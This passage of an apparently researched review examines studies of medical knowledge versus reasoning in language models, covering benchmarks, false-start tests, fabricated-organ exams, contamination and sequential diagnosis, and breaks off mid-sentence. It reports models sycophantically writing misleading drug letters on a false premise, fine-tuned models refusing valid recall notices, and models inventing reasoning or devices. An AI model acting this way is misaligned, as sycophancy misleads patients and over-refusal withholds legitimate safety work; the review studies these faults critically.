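The overall gap between knowledge and reasoning scores mostly reflects the difficulty of one test set, MedXpertQA, and leaving it out reverses the gap for all three models. MedXpertQA is much harder than the other large sets, and it supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Models do badly on both kinds of MedXpertQA question. For example, o4-mini scored 45.0% on those the classifier labelled reasoning and 41.7% on those it labelled knowledge.

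Comparing questions within a single exam avoids this problem, but the two kinds of question still differ in length. On MedQA, a gap remains but is small for the strongest model, o4-mini, which scored 94.8% on knowledge and 92.1% on reasoning. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, scored 87.3% and 80.0%. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o4-mini did better on reasoning (88.7%) than on knowledge (83.0%). The smaller models may well have had a real weakness in applying facts, but these results don't show that language models in general do. A fairer test would match the two kinds of question for difficulty, for example by the share of doctors who answer each correctly.

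Thapa and colleagues also compared knowledge and reasoning questions on tests without answer options, where the gap was much wider. A larger version of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 70.3% on knowledge and 37.5% on reasoning. But one of the two tests they combined mainly asks for facts and the other mainly asks for diagnoses from case reports, so the gap may again partly reflect which test the questions came from.

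### Starting the model from a wrong answer

Doctors often begin with a first impression and have to give it up when the evidence doesn't fit. To test whether models can do this, Thapa and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, naming a wrong option, expressing some doubt about it and announcing a second look. The model then had to continue the answer. They used three versions, each with a different wrong option, and averaged the results.

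| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after the wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 50.4 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 74.3 |

MedReason-8B, a small model trained on worked examples of medical reasoning, lost more than half of its accuracy, and in most of its failures it repeated the planted answer. o4-mini was unaffected. A planted answer can be expected to influence a model somewhat, since it becomes part of the text that the model continues, but the larger models were influenced much less.

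The test measures something that a normal exam score misses, but that may not be reasoning in particular. Thapa and colleagues report a larger effect on reasoning for most models, but they express each loss as a percentage of the starting score, which was lower for reasoning. In percentage points, the results are mixed. Llama-3.1-8B lost more on reasoning-heavy questions (17.3 points, against 13.9 on knowledge-heavy ones), while MedReason-8B lost more on knowledge-heavy questions (26.8 points, against 24.4). Training can also remove most of the weakness. When they added false starts to a quarter of the examples used to train a version of Llama, its loss fell from 19.3% of its normal accuracy to 4.9%. Its normal accuracy rose only slightly, so the training seems to have made the model better at resisting false starts more than it improved its medicine.

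### Scoring each step

Sorting questions does not show how a model reached its answer. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) returns to the chain of thought and replaces the expert reader with two calculations. One assesses the facts in the text, and the other measures the text's progress towards the correct answer. GPT-4o first splits the chain of thought into steps.

The Knowledge Index measures the facts. For each step, GPT-4o turns the medical claim into a question, a search program looks for relevant passages in medical textbooks, and GPT-4o judges whether the step agrees with them. If *cᵢ* is 1 when step *i* agrees with the textbooks and 0 when it doesn't, then for a chain of *t* steps:

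*Knowledge Index = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ) / t*

Information Gain measures progress. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the question and the steps up to a given point. The researchers then calculate the probability *Pᵢ* that it would write the correct answer after step *i*. They convert this into perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a text. For an answer of *N* tokens, the usual formula is:

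*PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N)*

A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of the correct answer. A perplexity of 4 means that it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. The gain from a step is the fall in perplexity that it brings, and Information Gain is the average over all the steps:

*Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t*

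Suppose a model reasons about the man with chest pain in three steps, and the correct answer is to scan his aorta. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Agrees with textbooks? | Perplexity afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | | 4.0 | |
| 1. Pain spreading to the back and unequal arm pressures suggest a torn aorta | Yes | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2. A torn aorta never changes the electrocardiogram | No | 2.6 | −0.1 |
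| 3. A CT scan can show whether the aorta is torn | Yes | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Two of the three claims are correct, so the Knowledge Index is 2/3, or 0.67. The gains add up to 2.6, so the Information Gain is 2.6/3, or about 0.87.

The intermediate perplexities cancel out when the gains are added, so the average is the starting perplexity minus the final one, divided by the number of steps, or (4.0 − 1.4)/3. It therefore depends on how many steps there are but not on which ones were useful. If the model had made the same argument in six shorter steps and reached the same final perplexity, its Information Gain would have halved to 0.43. An explanation with more steps scores worse than one with fewer, even if both are sound and equally convincing.

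In the study's main finding about training, fine-tuning a Qwen model on worked medical answers raised its Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 63.4 (on a scale of 0 to 100) but lowered its Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22. The researchers conclude that this kind of training adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning. They also observe that it makes the model write redundant steps, which would lower Information Gain even if the quality of the argument stayed the same.

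Information Gain also doesn't check logic. A step that states the correct answer will lower the perplexity a great deal, whether or not the earlier steps support it. A false claim can also lower it if the claim points toward the correct answer. The Knowledge Index is easier to interpret, but it depends on the search finding the right textbook passage, which was the weakest stage when Kim and colleagues examined retrieval.

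One example may be the study's most useful result for telling knowledge from reasoning. A fine-tuned model had to choose an eye treatment, and every medical claim in its chain of thought was correct. It still chose fluorometholone, a steroid, because it never considered ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. A reader can spot such a case when a high Knowledge Index appears beside a wrong answer, but neither score would show that the model had failed to compare the two drugs.

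Across the medical tests, the Knowledge Index had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy for the average scores. The correlation for Information Gain was about 0.3 lower. The researchers infer from this that most medical tests depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The evidence is thin because their main comparison has only four trained models, all of the same size and design. The two that started from the ordinary Qwen model were more accurate and had a higher Knowledge Index than the two that started from a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A gap like this between two pairs of models is enough to produce a high correlation, whatever caused the gap.

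The average Information Gain also depends largely on one test, MedMCQA. In the main comparison, gains were around 9 on MedMCQA and below 2 on each of the other four tests, so MedMCQA contributes about four fifths of the average. A model could improve on the other four tests and hardly change its average.

Some of the paper's figures don't match. The text gives the best model's average accuracy as 54.06%, but the table has 60.02%, the correct average of the five scores listed. The reported fall in Information Gain after fine-tuning is 38.9% in one place and 37.1% in another. Apparently the same fine-tuned model has an average gain of 2.35 in the main table and 0.22 in the comparison of training methods, probably because the two averages cover different tests. These discrepancies don't invalidate the method, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

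### Pairing a fact with its use

The most direct method is to ask a model for a fact and then give it a case that requires using that fact. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models this way, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

In the main task, each model read a short description of a patient or a trial, followed by a statement. It had to label the statement "entailment" if it followed from the description, "contradiction" if the two could not both be true, or "neutral" if the description left the matter open. For each case, the researchers also wrote two fact probes, one true and one false, about the medical point that the correct label depended on. The model had to mark each as true or false.

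One description is of a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her kidneys filter an estimated 25 mL of blood a minute, and a value below 30 means severe kidney failure. The statement paired with this description is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The answer key's label is "contradiction", because doctors should not give metformin to someone with such poor kidney function. The drug can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

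In the paper's example, the model correctly marked the probe about this danger as true. On the main task, it mentioned the danger in one answer and chose "contradiction". In another answer to the same question, it wrote that metformin is commonly used to control blood sugar but isn't known to protect the kidneys, and chose "neutral". That answer didn't mention the patient's kidney failure as a reason to avoid the drug.

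The researchers wrote ten cases for each of four tasks and collected ten answers per case, both with and without a chain of thought. The scores below are averages over the six models and both ways of asking.

| What the model has to judge | Fact probes | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a result shows that a treatment works | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Whether a drug and dose suit the patient | 0.96 | 0.05 |
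| Whether the evidence supports a doctor's diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Which risks are serious or still possible | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Jullien and colleagues report that the models scored 0.918 overall on the probes and 0.25 on the main tasks, although the main-task scores in their tables average 0.21. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it. They also describe the errors as systematic because, on average, 87% of a model's answers to the same case had the same label.

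But the scores on the main tasks are suspiciously low. Choosing among the three labels at random would score about 0.33, and the models scored lower than that on three of the four tasks. Poor reasoning should bring a model's score down towards chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the models were consistently applying some rule that differs from the answer key. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model and the weakest on the fact probes, scored highest on the risk task, with 0.27. o3, which was far better on the probes, scored 0.

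The metformin case suggests what that different rule might be. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a pair of sentences that cannot both be true in any possible situation. A woman with kidney failure who takes metformin risks lactic acidosis, but the drug could still lower her blood sugar, and she might never develop the complication. "Neutral" is therefore at least a defensible label under the paper's own definition.

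A defence that counts only clinically plausible situations that follow the treatment protocol makes the problem worse, because the prescription itself breaks the protocol. If no permitted situation contains this patient on this dose, the formal definitions make every statement about her both a consequence and a contradiction of the description. A better defence is that a clinician would read the statement as endorsing the treatment and would reject it. That reading is reasonable, but the models were told only to determine the relationship between the statement and the description.

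Every case in the drug-and-dose task follows the same template, and the correct answer is always "contradiction". A model that labels all such statements "neutral" will score 0, even if it identifies every danger. This could largely explain the lowest score in the study.

The cases about whether a treatment works have a clearer problem. In one, eight of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. Without an untreated group for comparison, nobody can tell whether it does. Jullien and colleagues call "neutral" the correct answer in their discussion, but their template for these cases gives "contradiction". If they scored the answers by the template, they marked correct answers as wrong.

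In other failures, which are harder to excuse, models had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion. One patient has fever, pain in her side, pain on urination and a urine culture that grew *E. coli*, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. One model answered "contradiction" because the doctor disagreed, even though its explanation acknowledged that the evidence supported a urinary infection. In another case, a woman has mild fever and pain near one kidney but no cough. One model accepted the statement that pneumonia had been ruled out because pneumonia was unlikely. "Neutral" would not have been the model's answer in either case, so the dispute over that label does not affect them.

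The fact probes were also easier in ways unrelated to reasoning. Random guessing would score 0.5 on them. The researchers told the models to use established medical knowledge on the probes, but not on the main task. Most importantly, the true probe about metformin states the danger and the kidney function that causes it, so the model only has to recognise that the statement is correct, whereas in the main task it has to notice the danger unprompted. That difference is part of what the researchers wanted to test, but a doctor would also find the probe easier.

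With only ten cases per task, one disputed label can change a task's score by up to ten percentage points. Repeating each case ten times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't add new cases. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive". The individual failures are good evidence that a model can know a fact and not use it, but the difference between 0.918 and 0.25 is not a good estimate of how often that happens.

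### Newer models on guidelines and laboratory reports

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems, most of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and OpenEvidence. Their benchmark has three levels, all in Chinese:

- 319 multiple-choice questions ask what a named guideline recommends.
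- 852 short cases state the clinical question and supply all the information needed to answer it.
- 365 cases contain a patient's complete laboratory report, including irrelevant results, with little background. They don't state the clinical problem, so the model has to find it.

Physicians wrote the marking criteria for the cases and linked each medical claim in the criteria to a passage in a guideline or textbook. A reader who doubts a score can therefore look up the evidence behind it, which would have helped with the disputed labels in Jullien and colleagues' test. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and an answer with any safety-critical error earns none.

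The models answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. Their scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.658 on the short cases and from 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.374 and 0.313 respectively. Zhao and colleagues also divided the marking criteria for the laboratory reports into stages. The table shows the average over the ten systems.

| Stage | Average score |
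|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.770 |
| Calculating an index or corrected value | 0.392 |
| Matching the findings to a rule and naming its source | 0.165 |
| Applying the rule to the patient | 0.366 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 |
| Avoiding listed critical errors | 0.955 |

The models usually noticed the abnormal results and seldom made a critical error, but they left out most of what the physicians wanted to see. On long patient records, too, the best models are accurate but incomplete.

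Some of the omissions are not failures of reasoning. To earn the points for matching, a model had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt only asked for an interpretation of the case. A model could apply the right rule without naming it, and all ten systems scored higher on application than on matching. The low score for recommendations may have a similar cause, since someone who asks for an interpretation may not expect a plan for further tests. Longer answers also scored higher. When the researchers asked two of the models for more or less detail, scores rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters.

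The calculation stage is better evidence of a real gap, because it doesn't require a citation and the automatic grader agreed closely with physicians on it. One case concerns a patient with fatty liver disease who may have scarring of the liver. Doctors can estimate that risk with the FIB-4 index, which uses the patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT:

*FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)*

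For a 60-year-old with an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 and a platelet count of 150, the index is (60 × 80)/(150 × 8) = 4.0, which suggests advanced scarring. None of the three results would look alarming alone. Any of these models could probably give the formula and do the arithmetic if asked, but here the model has to recognise from the report, without being prompted, that the index would be useful.

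The difference between the levels still overstates the gap between recalling knowledge and using it, because the guideline questions offered options and named the guideline, while the cases required free text. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, removing the options alone lowered scores sharply. Zhao and colleagues also did not test physicians, so it is unclear how many of these points a good doctor would earn on the same prompt. They do cite a review of 39 benchmarks that also found models did better on knowledge exams than on tasks closer to medical practice.

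### What each method means by reasoning

| Work | What counts as knowledge | What counts as reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | Facts in the model's text that the question did not supply | Written steps that an expert judges to be sound |
| Thapa and colleagues | Answering questions that need one fact | Answering questions that need several steps |
| *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* | Written claims that agree with textbooks | Average progress per step towards the correct answer |
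| Jullien and colleagues | Recognising whether a medical statement is true | Judging whether a statement follows from a case |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choosing what a named guideline recommends | Finding, calculating and applying what a patient's results call for |

The same answer can score well under one of these definitions and badly under another. An expert reader would credit a model with good reasoning if it wrote a long, careful and correct argument for scanning the man's aorta, but its Information Gain could be low because it took many steps. If a model recognised the torn aorta at once and wrote only "scan the aorta", the expert would find no reasoning to mark, while a test that scores the decision would give it full credit. Under the method that sorts the questions, both answers would count as successes on a reasoning-heavy case, even if the second came from memory of a nearly identical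 patient.

Human judges also find it difficult to separate knowledge from reasoning. Thapa and colleagues' annotators disagreed on almost a fifth of the questions. The physicians who checked Zhao and colleagues' grader agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. Better classifiers and graders can't remove this uncertainty, because they are trained on human judgements or checked against them.

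The results from each method show that correct facts are not enough. Liévin and colleagues' expert found at least four wrong answers with a reasoning error and no knowledge error. The model that chose the steroid eye treatment made no false medical claim. Some of Jullien and colleagues' models recognised a diagnosis in a probe but rejected it in the case.

The studies agree less on which ability limits models more, which probably depends on the model and the facts involved. Missing or false knowledge was common in InstructGPT's wrong answers, and it caused most of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined in small models. The leading systems of 2026 recall well-known guidelines almost perfectly, so more of their remaining errors on common conditions are likely to come from failing to identify which rule applies to a patient's findings. Missing knowledge is still a likely cause of errors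 on rare diseases and recent guidelines, which even large models recall poorly.

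## How models handle altered questions and false premises

A model that has learned from thousands of exam cases can often answer a new one because it resembles the old ones. This fails when some detail makes the usual answer wrong, so researchers test models by adding such a detail to a familiar kind of question. The man with chest pain would be a typical exam case for the clot-dissolving drug if he didn't also have back pain and unequal blood pressures. A model that still recommends the drug has relied on his resemblance to earlier cases without accounting for the details that make it the wrong treatment.

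A lower score after such a change is evidence of pattern matching only if the new question still has one right answer and has not become harder for some other reason. Both conditions are difficult to meet.

### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each case, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning each time. The researchers argue that a model that reasons its way to an answer should do equally well on both versions, because the medical problem is the same.

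All six models did worse. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models in the test, lost the least.

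The altered questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, which could explain part of the drop. In one question, the correct answer was originally "Reassurance". With that option gone, a model has to rule out all three of the others, whereas before it only had to choose the best of four. Exam questions also often ask for the *most* appropriate step, and the best of three poor options arguably still answers that question. The clinician's check removed almost a third of the questions, which suggests that the change often leaves no clear answer.

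"None of the above" tends to make exam questions harder for people too. Bedi and colleagues tested no doctors, so their results can't show whether the models lost more accuracy than doctors would. They also made "none of the above" the right answer every time, with no comparison set in which it was wrong. A model that avoids such options would therefore do badly on this test, and one that always chose them would score 100%. The differences between the models are more informative, since all six were tested in the same format and Llama lost more than four times as much accuracy as DeepSeek-R1.

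Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models, including some newer ones, on 100 hard MedQA questions and a matching set from MetaMedQA. MetaMedQA adds options such as "none of the above" and "I don't know", and includes some questions that are about fictional subjects or lack essential information. OpenAI's o3 fell from 78% on the first set to 64% on the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59% to 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 53% to 40%. MetaMedQA questions have six options instead of four, which would lower scores a little by itself. The drops are smaller than most of those Bedi and colleagues found, but MetaMedQA changes the correct answer in only some of its questions.

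Models from 2026 still score much lower when the answer options are removed. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, each of the twelve models lost between about 24 and 40 points, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which remained the best. The two that lost most were versions of MedGemma, Google's medically trained model. Their training may have taught them to make use of answer options in addition to teaching them medicine, although the smaller version lost no more than average on one of the three question sets. Larger models lost less on average than smaller ones from the same company, and their average lead grew from 10.1 points with options to 13.4 without.

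### Familiar cues that point the wrong way

Other researchers alter the patient. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to exploit the *Einstellung* effect, which is people's tendency to repeat a method that has worked before when a new problem calls for a different one. Their benchmark, mARC-QA, copies the format of the American licensing exam. Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the familiar conclusion. Others tempt the reader to act when essential information is missing, and offer the option of seeking it. Still others give a test result near a well-known cutoff and then describe circumstances in which that cutoff doesn't apply. (An example from ordinary practice is an oxygen saturation of 90%, which is worrying in most patients but acceptable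 in some people with chronic lung disease.)

In one scenario, a lethargic patient with no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Patients on anticoagulants in exam questions often turn out to have bleeding in the brain, but the researchers reason that this patient cannot. GPT-4o argued that the patient's abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, pointed to a possible bleed. An EEG could hardly be normal without a brain, so the result was not evidence of a bleed. The expected answer was to ask for more history before treating anything, because the question gave no information on whether the lethargy was new.

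This answer key is open to question, because a lethargic patient must have at least a brainstem, and blood vessels can bleed inside the skull even when most of the brain is missing. GPT-4o's argument from the EEG was poor, but a doctor might still want to rule out a bleed.

On a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 chose to recheck the pressure and claimed that a special cuff could measure it on the forehead, though no such cuff exists. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake.

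Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole test. DeepSeek-R1 came closest with 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the errors, because a panel of three physicians kept only questions that at least two of them thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

The physicians also missed a third of the questions, so the researchers checked whether the questions were at fault. They looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had answered wrongly. Over 15 attempts at each, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues argue that the model's answers would have varied if the questions were flawed. Vague questions would have that effect, but a model could give the same defensible answer every time to a question with a wrong answer key. Models did this on many of the questions whose keys Nananukul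 and Kejriwal found doubtful. On the nine questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues found that it had taken account of a detail that most of the physicians had missed, so at least some of the traps also mislead people.

These questions mislead newer models less often. When Merenda and colleagues gave models the same 100 questions, o3 scored 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%, both above the physicians' average. GPT-4o scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53%. The comparison with the physicians is rough, because Merenda and colleagues removed the option letters and had the models write out the full answer. The questions are also public, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

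Models sometimes scored lower with reasoning turned on. Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run with or without reasoning, scored 52.7% without it and 45.0% with it, and a smaller version's score fell from 49.0% to 35.7%. One possible reason is that 53 of the questions include an option to seek more information, so a model inclined to choose that option could gain points without noticing the trap.

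### An organ that does not exist

Besides altering questions to see how much a model loses when a familiar pattern stops working, researchers can test how much it scores with no relevant knowledge. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in all. Both models also translated everything into French.

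The tested models never saw the textbooks, and anyone without access to them should score about 25%. The models averaged 63.8%, while two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each scored 27%.

The models could not have known the answers, so they must have found clues in the questions and options. Griot and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 often relied on superficial cues and test-taking strategies, and justified its choices with invented reasoning. Medically trained models beat the general models they came from in English but not in French, which suggests that their extra training taught them something specific to English exam questions. Griot and colleagues also note that one earlier medical model gained 18.6% on medical tests after training on artificial exam questions, while another built on a similar foundation gained 4% after training on a much larger body of medical text.

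The 64% probably overstates what models can get from clues in a real exam, because language models wrote these questions. A model may give the correct option more detail or a more confident tone, and other models may be good at detecting this. Using two models to write the questions does not remove the problem if both write in similar ways. Real exams contain clues too. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which models often did better than a simple baseline when they saw only the options.

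### Remembered questions

A model can also do well on a test because its training text contained that test, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One sign is that a model can reconstruct a question from its answer options, as the strongest models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison sometimes could.

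A model may be able to guess a question from its answer options, so a successful reconstruction does not prove that it remembered the question. Merenda and colleagues reproduce one set of options: epinephrine, fresh frozen plasma, tranexamic acid, a steroid and an antihistamine. A doctor who had never seen the question could guess that it concerns a swollen airway. Models with higher exam scores also reconstructed more questions (a correlation of 0.87), which could mean that memory raised their scores or that better models guess better.

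Depending on the model, between 56% and 71% of all the questions were answered correctly even though the model could not reconstruct them, while between 7% and 25% were both answered correctly and reconstructed. When two models from the same company were compared, the questions that only the larger one answered correctly were also less familiar to it than average. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the scores, although a model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it.

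Familiarity mattered more when the models had to answer without options. They then scored 62.9% on questions they could reconstruct and 48.4% on the rest, a gap about twice as wide as with options. Some questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which would explain part of the gap in both settings.

Fresh questions would avoid the problem. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues developed MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can regenerate its questions, and used it to compare six leading models in a round-robin (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). But new questions written by language models may contain the same sort of clues as the questions about the Glianorex.

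### Decisions from hospital records

Test makers can also use real patient records instead of exam questions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* introduced MR-Bench, which draws on 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. The model receives the patient's diagnoses, medical history, allergies and medication on admission. In one task, it sees part of the patient's prescription list and has to pick the missing drug from eight options. Some of the wrong options are drugs known to interact badly with the right one. In the other task, it chooses which procedures the patient should have, and the wrong options come from other patients' records.

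| Model | Missing medication | Procedures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 55.0% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 73.8% | 64.1% |

*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA. Its average on MR-Bench is more than 30 points lower. The survey describes this kind of gap as the difference between passing exams and making real clinical decisions.

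But the answer key for MR-Bench is the treatment the hospital gave, which is not always the only reasonable one or even the best. Two good doctors may choose different drugs for the same patient, and the record will show only one choice. The admissions also come from four periods, so a model that follows current guidelines could lose marks for disagreeing with an older prescription. The survey gives no score for clinicians on the same tasks, and a doctor guessing a colleague's prescription from a summary might not do much better than 54%.

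The survey uses fixed options in MR-Bench because the score for open answers can depend on which model grades them. In its test, two models graded the same set of HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1, the official grader, gave them 24.7%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave them 42.0%. Fixed options make the score more repeatable, but a sensible treatment that isn't on the list gets no credit.

### Requests that rest on a falsehood

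In all of these tests, the model has to find the right answer. Users also make requests that assume something false, and then the right response is to point this out. For example, someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol) might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, and any reasons the model gave would be false.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested five models with prompts about 50 drugs, ranging from very common to rare. Each prompt asked for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead, even though the two names refer to the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter every time. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47 of the 50 drugs, and Llama 3 70B for 29.

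The models had the drug knowledge needed to refuse the request. In earlier work, the same group had found that all five could match these brand and generic names almost perfectly. To refuse, a model had to recall that match and infer that switching from a drug to itself cannot avoid its side effects. Chen and colleagues call the failure sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and suggest that it comes from training models to be helpful.

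The request is not quite as illogical as the paper suggests. Brand and generic versions can differ in their inactive ingredients, and a manufacturer may recall one contaminated product while the others stay on sale. A user could know of such a recall, but the prompt gave no such reason, and a careful assistant would have raised the point before writing to the public.

The best evidence that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it comes from changing the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, without giving them any information about drugs, GPT-4o went from refusing none of the requests to refusing 31 of 50, and GPT-4 refused 32. The researchers then combined this instruction with a reminder to recall how the brand and generic names match.

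| Model | Refusals, original prompt | Refusals, permission and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the correct reason in all of these refusals. Llama 3 8B usually refused without giving the reason, so it may only have become more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder is also hard to use, because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the user has wrong.

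Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals to requests that treat two names for the same drug as different drugs. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that were not in the training set. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose from 30% to 99%. Both models also became better at rejecting similar requests about singers, writers and places, such as ones that treated an author and the author's pen name as two people. Their scores on general and medical tests hardly changed.

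The training also made the models refuse some valid requests. Of 20 that the researchers wrote, half of them based on real drug recalls, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter or more of valid safety notices would be a serious fault in a hospital. With only 20 requests, the true rates could be quite different.

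These five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models. Later models show related failures, though. Mo and colleagues found that later models accepted absurd trial results, and in Kousar and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, approved prohibited doses. It was also too cautious on other dosing questions, so making it refuse more often would correct only one of these faults.

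## How models gather information before a diagnosis

An exam question about the man with chest pain would give his blood pressure in both arms. In a real emergency department, a busy team that had already seen the pattern of a heart attack might not measure the second arm, and then nobody would know the pressures differed. The writer of an exam case has already decided which questions to ask, which tests to order and which results to report, so a finding's presence in the text hints that it matters. A model that reads the finished case has to interpret the findings, but it doesn't have to look for them or decide when it has enough.

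### Asking, updating and stopping

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis step by step from incomplete information. A doctor starts with a list of possible explanations and a rough idea of how likely each is, then chooses a question or test that would help tell them apart. When the result arrives, the doctor adjusts the probabilities and decides whether to gather more information or act.

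Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose that 10% of patients with this man's symptoms and electrocardiogram have a torn aorta. Suppose also that 40% of patients with a tear have a large pressure difference between their arms, compared with 5% of patients without one. (All these numbers are invented.) After someone measures both arms and finds a difference, the probability of a tear is:

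*P(tear | difference) = (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.47*

If the readings from the two arms had matched, the same calculation would give a probability of about 0.07. Measuring the second arm is useful because the two possible results lead to very different probabilities. Repeating the electrocardiogram would help much less, since a tear can produce the same pattern as an ordinary heart attack.

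When to stop gathering information depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the probabilities. Even if the chance of an aortic tear is only 7%, a doctor might want to scan the aorta before giving a drug that could kill a patient who has one.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Microsoft that covers this whole process. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark uses 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The person or model taking the test sees two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order medical tests or give one final diagnosis.

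A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case report and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It gives a result for a "complete blood count" but not for "blood work", which is too vague. In early trials, doctors and models often requested information that the published case did not contain. Replying "not available" discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry and revealed that they led away from the answer, so the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

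Each test adds to a running cost, so ordering every available test carries a penalty. The researchers estimated test prices from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. A series of questions counts as one visit and costs $300.

Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or five counts as correct. A four means the diagnosis names the right disease but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Physicians who graded 112 of the same diagnoses disagreed with the Judge's verdict on five, and in four of those they thought the verdict was too strict.

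Microsoft also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It prompts a single language model to play five doctors:

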